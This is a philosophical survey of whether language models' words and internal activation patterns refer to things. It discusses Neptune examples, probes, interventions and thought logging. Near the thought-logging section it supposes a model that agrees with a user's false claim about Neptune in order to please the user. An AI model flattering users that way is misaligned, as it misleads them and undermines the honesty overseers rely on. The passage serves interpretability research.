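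But the designers' intentions are too general to give each name its referent. They wanted true answers to whatever users might ask, and most of them had probably never thought about Peano. If a model is trained only on text, only that text can connect its word "Peano" with the man, as the customer's details do at the bank. Wheeler himself holds that an accidental duplicate of a model, which nobody had trained on human writing, would not produce truths. His account is therefore better as an addition to Koch's than as a replacement.

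In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) applies Evans's distinction between the producers and consumers of a naming practice, and thinks a language model is a consumer. It has stored much of the information that people associate with a name, and can work out from a sentence that "Barbara" names a person and "NHS" an organisation. But it has no dealings of its own with the things named, so it depends on people who have them. A model that processed images from a telescope might qualify as a producer. Evans required speakers to intend to take part in one naming practice rather than another, mainly to settle which bearer of a shared name they mean. Grindrod drops this requirement and suggests that the rest of the conversation might settle which bearer is meant.

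Grindrod also draws on Millikan, who holds that a word or a type of sentence gets its function from the reason people have kept reproducing it. Declarative sentences, for instance, have the function of producing beliefs in hearers, and each one has that function whether or not anybody believes it. If this is right, it may be that people needed intentions to establish a convention but don't need them every time they follow it.

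### An argument that the outputs mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, defend the opposite conclusion. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. A string of characters could mean many different things, so its shape doesn't determine what it means on a particular occasion.
2. What determines this is the intentions of whoever produces it, together with their beliefs about what words mean.
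3. To have such intentions and beliefs, a producer needs internal states that correspond to the meanings of words and explain how the producer uses them.
4. Language models have no such states.
5. So language models don't have the intentions and beliefs that meaning requires.
6. So their outputs have no meaning.

In support of step 2, they describe a woman named Sita who sees something stuck in a window, takes it for an animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everybody else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. They think most people would judge that she has said something false. If so, her intention helps determine what "bat" means in her sentence, even though her hearers would naturally interpret it differently. It is enough that she has separate concepts for the animal and the equipment and that the first led her to speak; she needn't think explicitly about meaning.

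Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain the apparent meaning of a model's outputs as "ersatz" meaning. Readers treat the text as if a competent speaker had produced it, and often learn something true by doing so.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye admit that things without intentions can produce meaningful text. A photocopy of *Silent Spring* has a meaning because the copier preserves what Rachel Carson wrote. But they deny that language models preserve meaning in this way. They imagine a community whose language has the grammar of English but gives its words very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistical patterns as ours, engineers who trained a model on them would get the same network. They conclude that models respond to statistics and not to meaning.

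An externalist can accept everything in this story except the conclusion. The words of two identical models could refer to different things, as the two Oscars' words do, in this case because the words came from different communities.

### One word, several vectors

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for step 4. Tokens often don't match meaningful units of language, and training rewards a model only for predicting tokens. Their most specific reason is about how a network represents its input, which it does with lists of numbers called vectors. The characters "bat" have the same vector whether the text is about animals or cricket, so the vector can't determine whether the model's word refers to the animal or the cricket bat.

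This is correct only for the vector at the network's input. As Grindrod explains, older systems such as Word2vec had just one vector for "bank", whether the text was about rivers or money. Today's language models use a design called the transformer, which starts with a vector of this kind but then repeatedly replaces it with one that depends on the surrounding words. Leaving out some details, if *x*ⱼ is the vector for word *j*, one step computes a new vector for word *i* as

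*x*′ᵢ = Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ*Vx*ⱼ

Here *V* is a transformation the network learns in training. The weights *a*ᵢⱼ add up to 1, and each depends on how well word *j* matches word *i* by a measure the network also learns.

As a made-up example, suppose each vector has two numbers, the first for animals and the second for sport. "Bat" starts as (1, 1), "cave" as (2, 0) and "wicket" as (0, 2). If *V* changes nothing, and "bat" and the other word each get a weight of ½, the results are:

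| | Vector for "bat" |
|---|---|
| At the input | (1, 1) |
| After one step, near "cave" | (1.5, 0.5) |
| After one step, near "wicket" | (0.5, 1.5) |

Real vectors are much longer, and their individual numbers seldom have such a simple interpretation, but they also separate the senses of a word. Mandelkern and Linzen cite a 2019 study by Andy Coenen and colleagues of BERT, an early language model. In that study, the vectors for an ambiguous word formed a different cluster for each sense. Step 4 therefore can't rely on the claim that a model has only one state for "bat".

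Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that any set of vectors can be interpreted in many ways, so even separate clusters needn't be about animals and sports equipment. But the firing of neurons in Sita's brain can also be interpreted in many ways, and what gives any internal state its content is a separate question. If the model's states have suitable contents, they could count as implicit intentions by Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own standard, which requires only that a state with the right content explains the output. If they don't, step 4 is true, but not because the network can't tell the senses apart.

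In 2021 Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever rejected step 2, arguing that a name can refer to the dominant causal source of the information a system received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that if a famous boxer were the dominant source for "Muhammad", a model that told another Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer. In 2025 Cappelen and Dever rejected a different step, arguing that models do have intentions. They start from what models plainly seem to do, such as answering questions and making suggestions, and reason that answering requires knowledge and acting requires intention.

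This won't convince Hattiangadi and Schoubye, because calling an output an answer already implies that it means something. It is a better challenge to Koch, who assumes that models have no mental states because most philosophers think so. But Koch would welcome being wrong about this, since mental states would only make it easier for a model's words to refer.

### A dog called Neptune

Suppose a user tells a model that her new puppy, Neptune, won't eat, and the model replies, "Neptune may be anxious in his new home". The name surely refers to the puppy, although nearly every "Neptune" in the training text refers to the planet or the god.

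Koch's claim about design doesn't explain this. If the model used "Neptune" just as its training text does, the name would most likely refer to the planet. Koch allows that a chatbot can pick up a name from a user. The new reference is then confined to that chat, because most models don't learn from what users type. But we still have to explain why the model's word continues the user's practice and not the astronomers'. Engineers have built a system that continues whichever use of a name suits the conversation.

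In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) proposes that conversations select among "referential profiles". A profile is the pattern of descriptions, inferences, contrasts and corrections by which people keep track of what they are talking about. Training turns traces of these profiles into numerical structure, and the surrounding words activate the right one. Near "Paris", the word "Louvre" activates the profile of the French capital, and "Texas" activates that of the Texan city. The message about the puppy activates what the model has learned about puppies. But "an anxious puppy in a new home" fits thousands of dogs, just as "a physicist or something" fits many people besides Feynman, so the profile alone doesn't determine which puppy the message is about. The chain of use is also necessary, and Rhee doesn't offer profiles as a substitute for it.

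We can find the right chain by asking what the model's word depends on. If the user had called her puppy "Rex", the model would have produced "Rex may be anxious in his new home". If astronomers had named the planet "Janus" but the user had still called her puppy "Neptune", the model would still have produced "Neptune". So the word depends on what she named the puppy, not on what Le Verrier named the planet.

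The same test works when the model makes a mistake. Suppose the user asks how old Neptune is now, meaning the puppy, and the model produces "Neptune is about 4.5 billion years old". If the puppy had been called Rex, the model wouldn't have given that age. The name in this sentence leads back to astronomers, so the sentence is a true statement about the planet, though it doesn't answer the user's question. We would say the same about a person who misunderstood the question and gave that answer. In other cases a name may depend equally on both chains, and there may be no fact about which chain it continues. Green accepts this for "Aristotle", which might refer to the philosopher or the shipping magnate.

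Hattiangadi and Schoubye would object that a speaker who gives a pet a name she already knows needs a second concept for that name. But a model's internal state for "Neptune" depends on the surrounding words, so it differs between a conversation about a puppy and one about planets. If such states have content, this difference could serve as a second concept. Even if they have none, the name may still refer to the puppy, as words in a photocopy keep their reference, because the model took it from someone who meant the puppy.

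In this example, the dependence on the user's message plays the role that Kripke gave to the learner's intention, so a name can apparently be passed along the chain without an intention at every link. It is harder to see how a name could begin without one. Suppose the user asks for suggestions and the model produces a list that includes "Neptune". The puppy doesn't have that name until she chooses it, and if she closes the chat and never thinks of it again, nobody has named anything. Michaelson, however, thinks people can baptise things without meaning to, if a settled practice later grows out of what they did. If he is right, a model could perhaps start a chain of use as well as continue one.

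## What would fix the meaning of an artificial system's internal states

When a language model produces "Neptune has a moon called Triton", the name "Neptune" comes from a public language, and it may refer to the planet because of how people have used it since 1846. To produce the sentence, the model computes many numbers that nobody uses to communicate. No baptism or community convention has given these numbers a referent, so if some of them stand for Neptune, something else has to explain why.

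A model's answers don't reveal what its internal states stand for. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability*, recalls Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do sums by tapping his hoof but was responding to slight movements of people who knew the answer. A model might give correct answers about Neptune because its states track facts about the planet, or because they track which words people tend to write together. Grzankowski concludes that researchers have to look inside the model to find out which.

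### Vehicle and content

A vehicle is the physical or computational item that carries a content. In a neural network, the likeliest vehicles are patterns of activation, which are patterns in the numbers the network computes from a particular input. At each stage of processing, a language model has a vector *h* for each token, often thousands of numbers long. A pattern can be a direction *v* in the space of such vectors, and its strength for a given token is

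*h* · *v* = *h*₁*v*₁ + *h*₂*v*₂ + … + *h*ₙ*v*ₙ

A single pattern can therefore involve thousands of numbers, and each number can contribute to many patterns.

Suppose researchers find a direction in a model's activations that is strongly active when the text is about Neptune, even if the text says only "the eighth planet". *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes a real pattern of this sort in Claude 3 Sonnet that appears in response to both text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it.

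Researchers often call such a thing a "feature". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that the word sometimes means the direction inside the network and sometimes the bridge or planet outside it. "The model has a Neptune feature" could then mean that a certain vehicle exists or that the model represents Neptune, and the first could be true without the second. The Neptune pattern has at least four candidate contents:

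- the planet Neptune
- the word "Neptune"
- texts about the planet
- the planet and the sea god together

A language model might have an internal pattern of activity that appears both when a text names Neptune and when it describes the planet without naming it. If the pattern's content depends on what produces it, the word "Neptune" is a poor candidate for that content. The word is a good candidate if content depends on what the pattern produces and the pattern's main effect is to make "Neptune" a more probable next token.

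If stories about the sea god also produce the pattern, the god becomes a candidate for what it represents. We could then say that the pattern represents both the planet and the god, or that it represents only the planet and the model has made an error, like the farmer who takes a muddy horse for a cow. A causal theory has the further difficulty that the god doesn't exist and has never caused anything, so the theory would have to treat texts about him as the cause instead.

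The hardest question is whether the pattern represents Neptune or texts about Neptune. The pattern varies with the subject of the text, not with the planet's presence, because Neptune is always there. However, the girl in the classroom also thinks of Neptune mainly when somebody mentions it, and nobody concludes that she is thinking about sentences. The table shows the content that the pattern would most plausibly have under each theory.

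| What fixes the content | Likely content of the pattern | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the input | Texts about the planet, or about planet and god if both produce the pattern | The full range of inputs that produce it |
| The main source of the information connected with the pattern | The planet | Where the information in the training texts came from |
| The pattern's effects on later processing | The word, if it mainly makes "Neptune" more probable; the planet, if it guides answers and actions suited to the planet | What changes when researchers strengthen or remove the pattern |
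| A function acquired by predicting text | Texts about the planet, or possibly the planet | Why the pattern made predictions more accurate |
| A function acquired through feedback or action | The planet, if success depended on facts about it | What training rewarded, and how the pattern helped |
| The best overall interpretation | The planet, if this makes the best sense of the whole system | Everything the system computes and does, and its surroundings |

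### Theories without their human parts

In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever proposed a method for adapting theories of reference to artificial systems, which they called anthropocentric abstraction. Philosophers designed these theories for people, so they mention things that perhaps only people do, such as looking at an object, deciding to name it and intending to use the name as others do. Cappelen and Dever suggested working out what each of these contributes to reference, then looking for something in an artificial system that does the same job in a different way.

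One example is a program that rates some loan applicants as "high risk". The program can't point at risky borrowers and introduce a term for them. But engineers trained it on records of past borrowers, and this may connect its states with risk much as early samples connected "gold" with a metal.

The method is attractive because it doesn't assume that reference works in machines exactly as it does in us, but it is hard to know what we can safely remove. Evans, for example, proposed that a name refers to the dominant source of the information speakers associate with it. If we apply this to the Neptune pattern and leave out the speakers, the planet seems to be the source, since it caused the observations that people wrote about, but the texts are also a source. Evans could exclude books about a person as the referent of that person's name because speakers are interested in the person, not the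 books. If we remove the speaker's interests because a model may not have any, we also remove the basis for choosing between the planet and the texts.

In a 2026 blog post, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière accept that the best theory of content for neural networks may differ substantially from the best theory for animals. But they suggest that it should still distinguish content from correlation, explain how errors are possible, identify the vehicles of content (the internal states that carry it) and help us predict what happens when we alter them. A theory that lists only the sources of a network's information doesn't explain what would count as an error.

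### The vector grounding problem

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer program could mean anything apart from what people read into them. He imagined trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. The learner can look up one string of characters and find others, but never gets from the characters to the things they stand for. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) raises the same problem for language models, which calculate with vectors instead of symbols. A vector related only to other vectors seems to have no more connection to things in the world than a word in that dictionary has for the learner.

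In this debate, "grounding" can mean a connection between words and sensory images, a connection between one word and others, a common understanding between speakers, or a system's ability to consult a database. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that none of these solves the problem, because sensory images, other words, speakers' thoughts and database entries must get their own content from somewhere. In their view, the vectors need referential grounding, a connection to the things they represent.

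In one thought experiment, a brain implant records everything a person perceives and does. Engineers give the implant to millions of people at birth and train a network to predict the next few seconds of a recording. The network's states for "football" would be richly connected with the look of a pitch and the movements of kicking. But the network would have learned from people's recordings and would never have touched a ball, so in this respect it would be like a model trained on text.

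Coelho Mollo and Millière draw on theories like Millikan's and Shea's to state two conditions for referential grounding:

1. The state carries information about the thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes.
2. Evolution, learning or training preserved the state because carrying that information was useful.

The Neptune pattern meets the first condition fairly easily. Astronomers observed the planet, people wrote about what they found, and engineers trained the model on the writing. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this with human knowledge of enriched uranium. Hardly anyone has been near any, but people can think about it because others have told them about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't conclude that a model understands what its states represent, since neurons in the visual cortex can represent edges without understanding them.

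The second condition is more controversial. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but says the problem is still unsolved.

### What prediction selects for

The first stage of training rewards a model only for predicting the next token. Suppose one of the training documents is Le Verrier's letter to Galle, and the next token is part of his figure for the size of Neptune's orbit. The correct prediction is the figure he wrote, about 36 AU, even though the true one is about 30. At this stage, the model can fail only by mispredicting the text, even where the text is wrong about Neptune.

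Even so, a model that has to predict both this letter and a modern encyclopedia will probably do better if it keeps track of which planet they are about and what people knew at the time. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from ultimate functions it may acquire while learning to predict. Their most convincing example is Othello-GPT, a network trained only on written lists of moves in the board game Othello. The network developed states that correspond to the positions of the pieces. It had to predict legal moves, and the position determines which moves are legal, so tracking the position plausibly became one of its functions.

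A complete and accurate list of Othello moves determines the position on the board, so it can't mislead the network about that position, but texts about Neptune can all contain the same mistake. If everybody had kept repeating Le Verrier's figure, training on prediction would have rewarded the model for repeating it too, and no later observation of the planet could have corrected the model unless someone wrote about it. This doesn't prove that the pattern isn't about Neptune, since Le Verrier was also wrong about the orbit and still thought about the planet. But his ideas could be tested against observations of the planet, and nothing in this stage of training tests the model's ideas that way.

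Some researchers point instead to similarities of structure. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe experiments in which researchers recovered the rough geographical coordinates of cities from language models' internal states. They also describe a test in which GPT-3, after seeing numerical codes for some colours, gave good codes for others. A model's states for the planets might likewise have an arrangement that mirrors the order of the planets' orbits. But Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that such a mapping is enough for content, because mappings between two sets of things are too easy to find. (They allow that logical words such as "and" may be an exception.)

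Landau and Keren make a similar criticism of the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis", which holds that the internal structures of different models become more alike as the models grow because they all approximate the structure of one reality. A 2026 reanalysis by Gröger and colleagues found that larger models are also more likely to appear similar by chance, and many of the reported effects disappeared when they corrected for this. Landau and Keren add that even a genuine similarity between two models does not determine what the states in either model represent. If we swap Neptune and Mars throughout our interpretation of both models, the models remain just as similar to each other.

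### Feedback, images and tools

After this first stage, developers usually train a model on human feedback. The model produces several answers to a question, people rank them by standards such as helpfulness and truthfulness, and the developers train a second model to predict the rankings. They then adjust the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this gives the first model a function that concerns the world, because whether an answer about Neptune is truthful depends on Neptune. If training preserves the Neptune pattern because it helps the model give true answers, the pattern meets their second condition, even if some of the model's answers are still false.

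One worry is that people can reward only what they believe to be true. If all the raters thought that Neptune was 36 AU from the Sun, the model would learn to give that figure. The raters may have wanted to reward truth, but training responds to their rankings, so the pattern's function may be to help the model produce answers that people approve of. As with the frog that snaps at flies, the two possible targets, here truth and approval, usually coincide. Unlike Dretske's theory, a theory of artificial content can assume human intentions, but it still has to show that training carried them out. I think feedback supports the view that the pattern is about the planet only to the extent that raters check answers against reliable evidence.

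Raters may also never have asked about Neptune. Even so, if training gave the model a general mechanism for tracking whatever a question is about, the Neptune pattern could have what Millikan calls a derived function, in this case tracking Neptune.

Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. Showing a model a photograph of Neptune doesn't by itself make the model's success depend on being right about the planet. The network CLIP, for instance, learned to match pictures with their captions. A state that responds both to the word "Neptune" and to a photograph of a blue disc helps CLIP succeed if it leads to the right match, whether or not the caption is true.

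Having a body isn't sufficient either. In the robot system SayCan, a language model broke instructions such as "bring me an apple" into simple steps, and other software carried them out. The developers didn't train the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so the robot's movements couldn't give the model's states new functions. In an earlier experiment, by contrast, a network controlled a figure in a virtual room. It looked at an unfamiliar object, received the text "This is a dax", and was then rewarded according to whether it picked up the dax. Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that the network's states came to represent the objects in that virtual world.

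Current systems make such cases more common. Developers train most of them with feedback, many accept images, and many can run programs, search for information and operate other software. In their post, Coelho Mollo and Millière mention Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language and movements, so some of its states persist because they help it act successfully.

Suppose developers connect a language model to a telescope and ask it to photograph Neptune. It looks up the planet's position, points the telescope, examines the picture and corrects its aim. If the developers reward it for photographs that really show Neptune, and the Neptune pattern helps it find the planet, the pattern acquires a history much like that of Galle's and later astronomers' thoughts. If they add the telescope only after training, the pattern lacks this history. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest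 that a model may still acquire a temporary function within a single conversation, because it can learn a new task from instructions and examples without any change to its permanent settings. On that view, the pattern could be about the planet during a session with the telescope and have less definite content in other conversations.

Tools also make it harder to say which system has the content. The position of Neptune may be in a file, the plan in a separate program and the Neptune pattern in the language model, and only the three together can find the planet. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that different components may need different explanations of their content. They also take seriously the possibility that some contents match no human concept. The Neptune pattern might track a combination of the planet's properties and the ways people write about it that was useful in training but has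 no name in English, in which case none of the four candidates would be exactly right.

### Where representation begins

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (Wu, 2026) raises a more general objection to theories of content. These theories explain why a state represents one thing rather than another. Wu asks how a system that represents nothing comes to have representations, and argues that the main theories presuppose a system already organised to use them.

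Wu distinguishes three things an internal state might do. It may carry natural information, as smoke does about fire. It may encode statistical regularities, as a language model's vectors do. Or it may represent something in a stronger sense, which requires that the state is directed at something, that the system uses the state in a way that is sensitive to what the state is about, and that the system's own organisation makes a mismatch count as a failure. Training can clearly produce states that encode statistics, and Wu asks what would turn one of them into a representation in the stronger sense.

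Wu argues that teleosemantics presupposes representation, while accepting that natural selection and training don't require anything to have content beforehand. In teleosemantics, a state has content only if another part of the system uses it to guide what the system does. Wu thinks that describing this part as using the state in the relevant way already treats the system as one that represents. Explaining how that part arose requires another part that was already organised in the same way, and so on.

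We can avoid this circularity in a neural network because we can describe the user of a state without saying what the state means to it. The later stages of the model multiply the numbers in the Neptune pattern by other numbers, add the results and eventually produce a token. We can describe this processing, and the training that shaped it, without mentioning content. Wu can still deny that such processing is enough to make the pattern a representation, but that is a different objection. It depends on a further condition on representation, and Wu doesn't propose a theory that would supply one.

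Wu also cites tests from 2023 and 2024 in which language models did worse when the correct answer departed from familiar patterns of wording. Current models reason much more reliably, but Wu's main argument doesn't depend on these tests, and better reasoning would not by itself show how representation begins.

### Logging a model's thoughts

Even if the Neptune pattern represents the planet, we can't tell from its presence what the model takes to be true of Neptune, because the pattern may be equally strong whether the model accepts or rejects that Neptune has rings. Chalmers therefore distinguishes the interpretation of concepts from propositional interpretability, which seeks a system's attitudes to whole propositions, such as beliefs, goals and degrees of confidence. One of his reasons is safety, since it matters a great deal whether an AI system expects a war or has one as its goal.

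Chalmers proposes that researchers try to build a "thought logging" system, which would list another system's attitudes as they change. For the model with the telescope, part of a log might read:

- Goal: I photograph Neptune.
- Judgment (confidence 0.9): Neptune is in the field of view.
- Goal: I open the shutter.
- Action: I open the shutter.

A complete log of a system's attitudes may be impossible, because anyone who believes that Neptune is cold arguably also believes that Neptune is cold or Mars is green, and endlessly many similar things. Chalmers suggests listing only the currently active attitudes, or the most important ones. He would also like the log to record which attitudes were reasons for others, and which mechanisms produced them. To avoid disputes about whether AI systems have minds, he allows "generalized" attitudes, which even a thermostat has when it registers one temperature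 and aims at another.

Chalmers draws on Lewis, who asked how someone who knew all the physical facts about a man called Karl could work out his beliefs, desires and meanings. Researchers can record nearly everything a neural network computes, though nobody has such complete knowledge of a person. They would still need a theory of content to turn those records into a log of any beliefs and desires the network has.

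In his survey of such theories, Chalmers finds two main kinds of principle. Information principles base a state's content on what the state correlates with, and use principles base it on the processing and behaviour the state leads to. He thinks information principles work well for perception but badly for abstract concepts such as addition and democracy. Use principles work better for these but often leave several contents possible, so many recent theories combine the two. A combined theory could take the planet as the content of the Neptune pattern if the model uses the pattern to find the planet and answer questions about it, even though texts usually produce the pattern. Chalmers finds it tricky to say whether the attitudes of a model trained only to predict words are about words or the world, but he thinks such models can represent at least the structure of the world outside language.

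If externalism is right, identical networks could represent different planets because their training texts came from different communities. A log based only on the networks' numbers then couldn't show which planet each one represented. Chalmers suggests including facts about a system's surroundings, or using contents that don't depend on them, such as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". For Neptune, the natural substitute is "the planet that my training texts call 'Neptune'". But this makes the texts part of the content, and a model could have the Neptune pattern without representing anything about its training.

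*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, argues that an AI agent's thought log may have no unique correct version. If interpretationism is correct and several incompatible interpretations are equally good, the log reflects the choices of the people who built it. The abstract concludes that we must either give up interpretationism or justify constraints strict enough to leave a single interpretation.

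How much this matters depends on how the interpretations differ. If one log lists a desire to photograph Neptune and another lists a desire to photograph Neptune's visible surface, we will almost always expect the same behaviour from either. A disagreement about beliefs and goals can be much more serious. Suppose a user insists that Neptune is the planet closest to the Sun, and the model agrees. One log could list this false belief and the goal of telling the truth, while another could list the true belief that Neptune is beyond Uranus and the goal of pleasing the user. Both explain the answer, but they predict different answers to a user who has expressed no opinion. One may also fit what happened inside the model better. If the states that normally lead it to place Neptune beyond Uranus were active when it agreed with the user, and it had recently gained approval by agreeing with people,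 the second log is the better explanation.

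## What experiments on internal states can settle

When a model agrees with a user who says Neptune is the closest planet to the Sun, one log might list a false belief and another a goal of pleasing the user. To choose between them, researchers would have to find out which sentences the model internally treats as true. They usually study such questions with a probe, a small separate program that takes some of a model's activations as input and predicts a fact about what the model is processing. Researchers train the probe on examples with known answers and test it on new ones.

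### What a probe can show

Othello-GPT is a network that learned the game of Othello from written lists of moves. Researchers trained probes to predict from its activations whether each of the board's 64 squares was black, white or empty. Goldstein and Levinstein report in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, explains what such a result establishes. Let *Z* be the state of a square and *h* the network's activations. The information that *h* carries about *Z* is

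*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*)

Here *H*(*Z*) measures our uncertainty about the square before we look at the activations, and *H*(*Z* | *h*) measures what remains afterwards. If black, white and empty are equally likely, *H*(*Z*) is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Activations that fully determined the state of the square would carry all 1.58 bits, and activations unrelated to the board would carry none. A successful probe puts a lower bound on the information the activations carry, but a failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent, because a better probe might succeed.

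Probes are a good test for theories that base content on correlation, but a complex probe can find information that the network has no way of using. Baker and colleagues give the example of the retina. Its output contains the information that a certain object is in view, but the brain has to process that output much further before it can act on the information. Similarly, a probe might recover the list of Othello moves from the activations, learn the rules and work out the board position, even if the network had never done so. For this reason, researchers often use only very simple probes.

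Researchers also have to check that the probe has found the right property. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe a test of probes that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained to tell true sentences from false ones. The probes were right over 80% of the time on a set of common facts. The set contained no negations, so Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France". Accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even when they trained the probes on some negated sentences. The probes had found some property other than truth that correlated with truth in the original sentences.

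Negations are easy to add, but other properties are harder to separate from truth. Researchers can test a probe only on facts they are sure of, and nearly all such facts are also easy to verify online and widely believed.

Even a nearly perfect correlation doesn't establish what would count as an error. If the Neptune pattern sometimes appears in stories about the sea god, a probe can't show whether the network is then wrong or the pattern represents both the planet and the god, because the researcher who trained the probe chose which texts to label "Neptune". The forum post *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* objects to information-based accounts of representation for this reason. When a genuine representation is wrong, it would have to be wrong by the system's own standards, not an interpreter's. A language model that predicts the next token well seems to make no error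 by its own standards.

In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) try to define error within an informational account. They define a state as representing whatever a given procedure reads out from it, and as misrepresenting if the readout differs from the true signal. If someone sees a rope and reports a snake, his brain state misrepresents the rope as a snake. This is the right answer, but it depends on taking the person's report as the readout and the kind of object as the true signal. If we had asked only whether the thing was long and thin, he would have made no mistake. A theory of content for a neural network still has to specify which readout and which signal are relevant.

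### Changing the state

In an intervention, researchers change a network's activations while it is running to find out what depends on them. In Othello-GPT, researchers edited the activations that the probes had used, for example to make a square read as black instead of white. The network's predictions changed to fit the edited board, even when no legal game could have led to that board. This is much better evidence than the probes alone provide, because it shows that the network relies on these activations to predict moves. The same method works for grammar. After "I ate these", a model should give "apples" a higher probability than "apple". If researchers change the suspected plural state to a singular one and "apple" becomes more likely, the model was using that state.

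Harding turns this into a general test of whether a network uses information about a property. Researchers remove the information from the activations, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the network does worse at its task. After the removal, no plausible probe should be able to detect the property, since nobody knows exactly how the later parts of the network use the activations. It is also difficult to leave everything else unchanged. To choose between "waves" and "wave" in "The man with the children ... at us", a model needs the information that "man" is singular and that it is the subject. If the edit damages both, researchers can't tell from a wrong answer which one the model was using.

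Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that researchers often draw stronger conclusions than their methods support. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests. If a probe can predict refusals from a layer's activations, refusal is decodable there, but the model may not represent it there. If editing the activations changes how often the model refuses, those activations affect refusal under the tested conditions, but they may not be *the* mechanism of refusal, and the effect may disappear with new kinds of prompt.

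Joshi and colleagues also argue that experiments can separate two properties only if the properties sometimes vary independently. If the tone of the texts changes whenever their topic does, no method can show which of the two a state tracks. This is an experimental version of the qua problem. Any text about Neptune is also about a thing with Neptune's surface, so researchers would need a task in which the difference mattered to separate the planet from its surface.

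### A small example of causal abstraction

One successful edit shows that a state affects the network's behavior, but not what procedure the network follows. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) proposes a stricter test. A network carries out a procedure if we can translate its states into the procedure's steps, and every intervention on the network then has the effect the procedure predicts.

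A simplified version of their example starts with four inputs, *x*₁ to *x*₄, each 0 or 1. The procedure is:

1. Check whether *x*₁ = *x*₂.
2. Check whether *x*₃ = *x*₄.
3. Output 1 if both checks gave the same answer, and 0 if they didn't.

The network contains no checks, only numbers. It computes

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)  *h*₂ = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁)
*h*₃ = max(0, *x*₃ − *x*₄)  *h*₄ = max(0, *x*₄ − *x*₃)

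and outputs 1 if *h*₁ + *h*₂ = *h*₃ + *h*₄, and 0 otherwise. The proposed translation is that check 1 has the answer "yes" when *h*₁ = *h*₂, and check 2 when *h*₃ = *h*₄.

For the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, the four numbers are 1, 0, 0, 0, and the output is 0. This fits the procedure, since the checks give "no" and "yes". We then run the network on 0, 0, 1, 1, where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are both 0, and copy these two values into the first run. This changes the answer to check 1 from "no" to "yes", so the procedure predicts that the output will change to 1, and it does. If every such exchange has the predicted result, the procedure is a causal abstraction of the network. A network that had only memorised the right output for each of the 16 possible inputs would have no states for which these exchanges worked.

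Causal abstraction identifies vehicles and describes what they do, which is what a use-based theory needs, but it doesn't establish what they are about. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ record whether two observatories have seen Neptune, the pair *h*₁ and *h*₂ tracks whether the observatories agree. If the inputs come from light switches, the same numbers track whether the switches are in the same position.

The test also depends on which translations we allow. Geiger and colleagues describe a second system that performs check 1 and computes the final output, but never performs check 2 separately. We can still work out the answer to check 2 from the result of check 1 and the final output. If we allow this as a translation, the second system also counts as carrying out the procedure. So if our rule about translations is very permissive, we will attribute to systems steps that they never take separately.

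### Standards for representation and belief

Harding suggests three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. In an imaginary example, the model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that this happened because the model treated "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if some state can cause the rest of the network to treat a noun as a verb.

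In this framework, what counts as an error depends on the task, which Harding leaves researchers to specify. A state that leads the model to Le Verrier's figure of 36 AU is correct if the task is to continue his letter, but wrong if the task is to calculate where Neptune is. Researchers can therefore use the framework to test whether a pattern represents something relative to a task, but a theory of content has to explain which task matters.

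Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, offers similar conditions but connects representation with reliable behaviour instead of success. Someone who holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but she is still holding a map of Toronto. This seems right, and it means a model can represent Neptune's position even if it consistently uses the information badly. Yetman concludes that language models have representations, but takes no position on whether these are about the world or only about text.

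Herrmann and Levinstein set standards for beliefs. They ask whether some state marks sentences as true or false, and whether it meets four requirements, each to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** the sentences it marks as true are mostly true, on subjects where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** it gives consistent results for negations, combinations and paraphrases of a sentence.
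- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading it works for different subjects, such as geography and arithmetic.
- **Use:** the model relies on it in producing its output.

None of these is enough by itself. For example, being believed by most Westerners is also a fairly coherent property of sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the accuracy requirement with Davidson's principle of charity. They considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, as Grandy and Lewis did for people, but decided that reasonableness was too hard to test. Their standards therefore fit interpretationism better than they fit the other theories, and an interpretationist could treat them as part of what makes an interpretation best.

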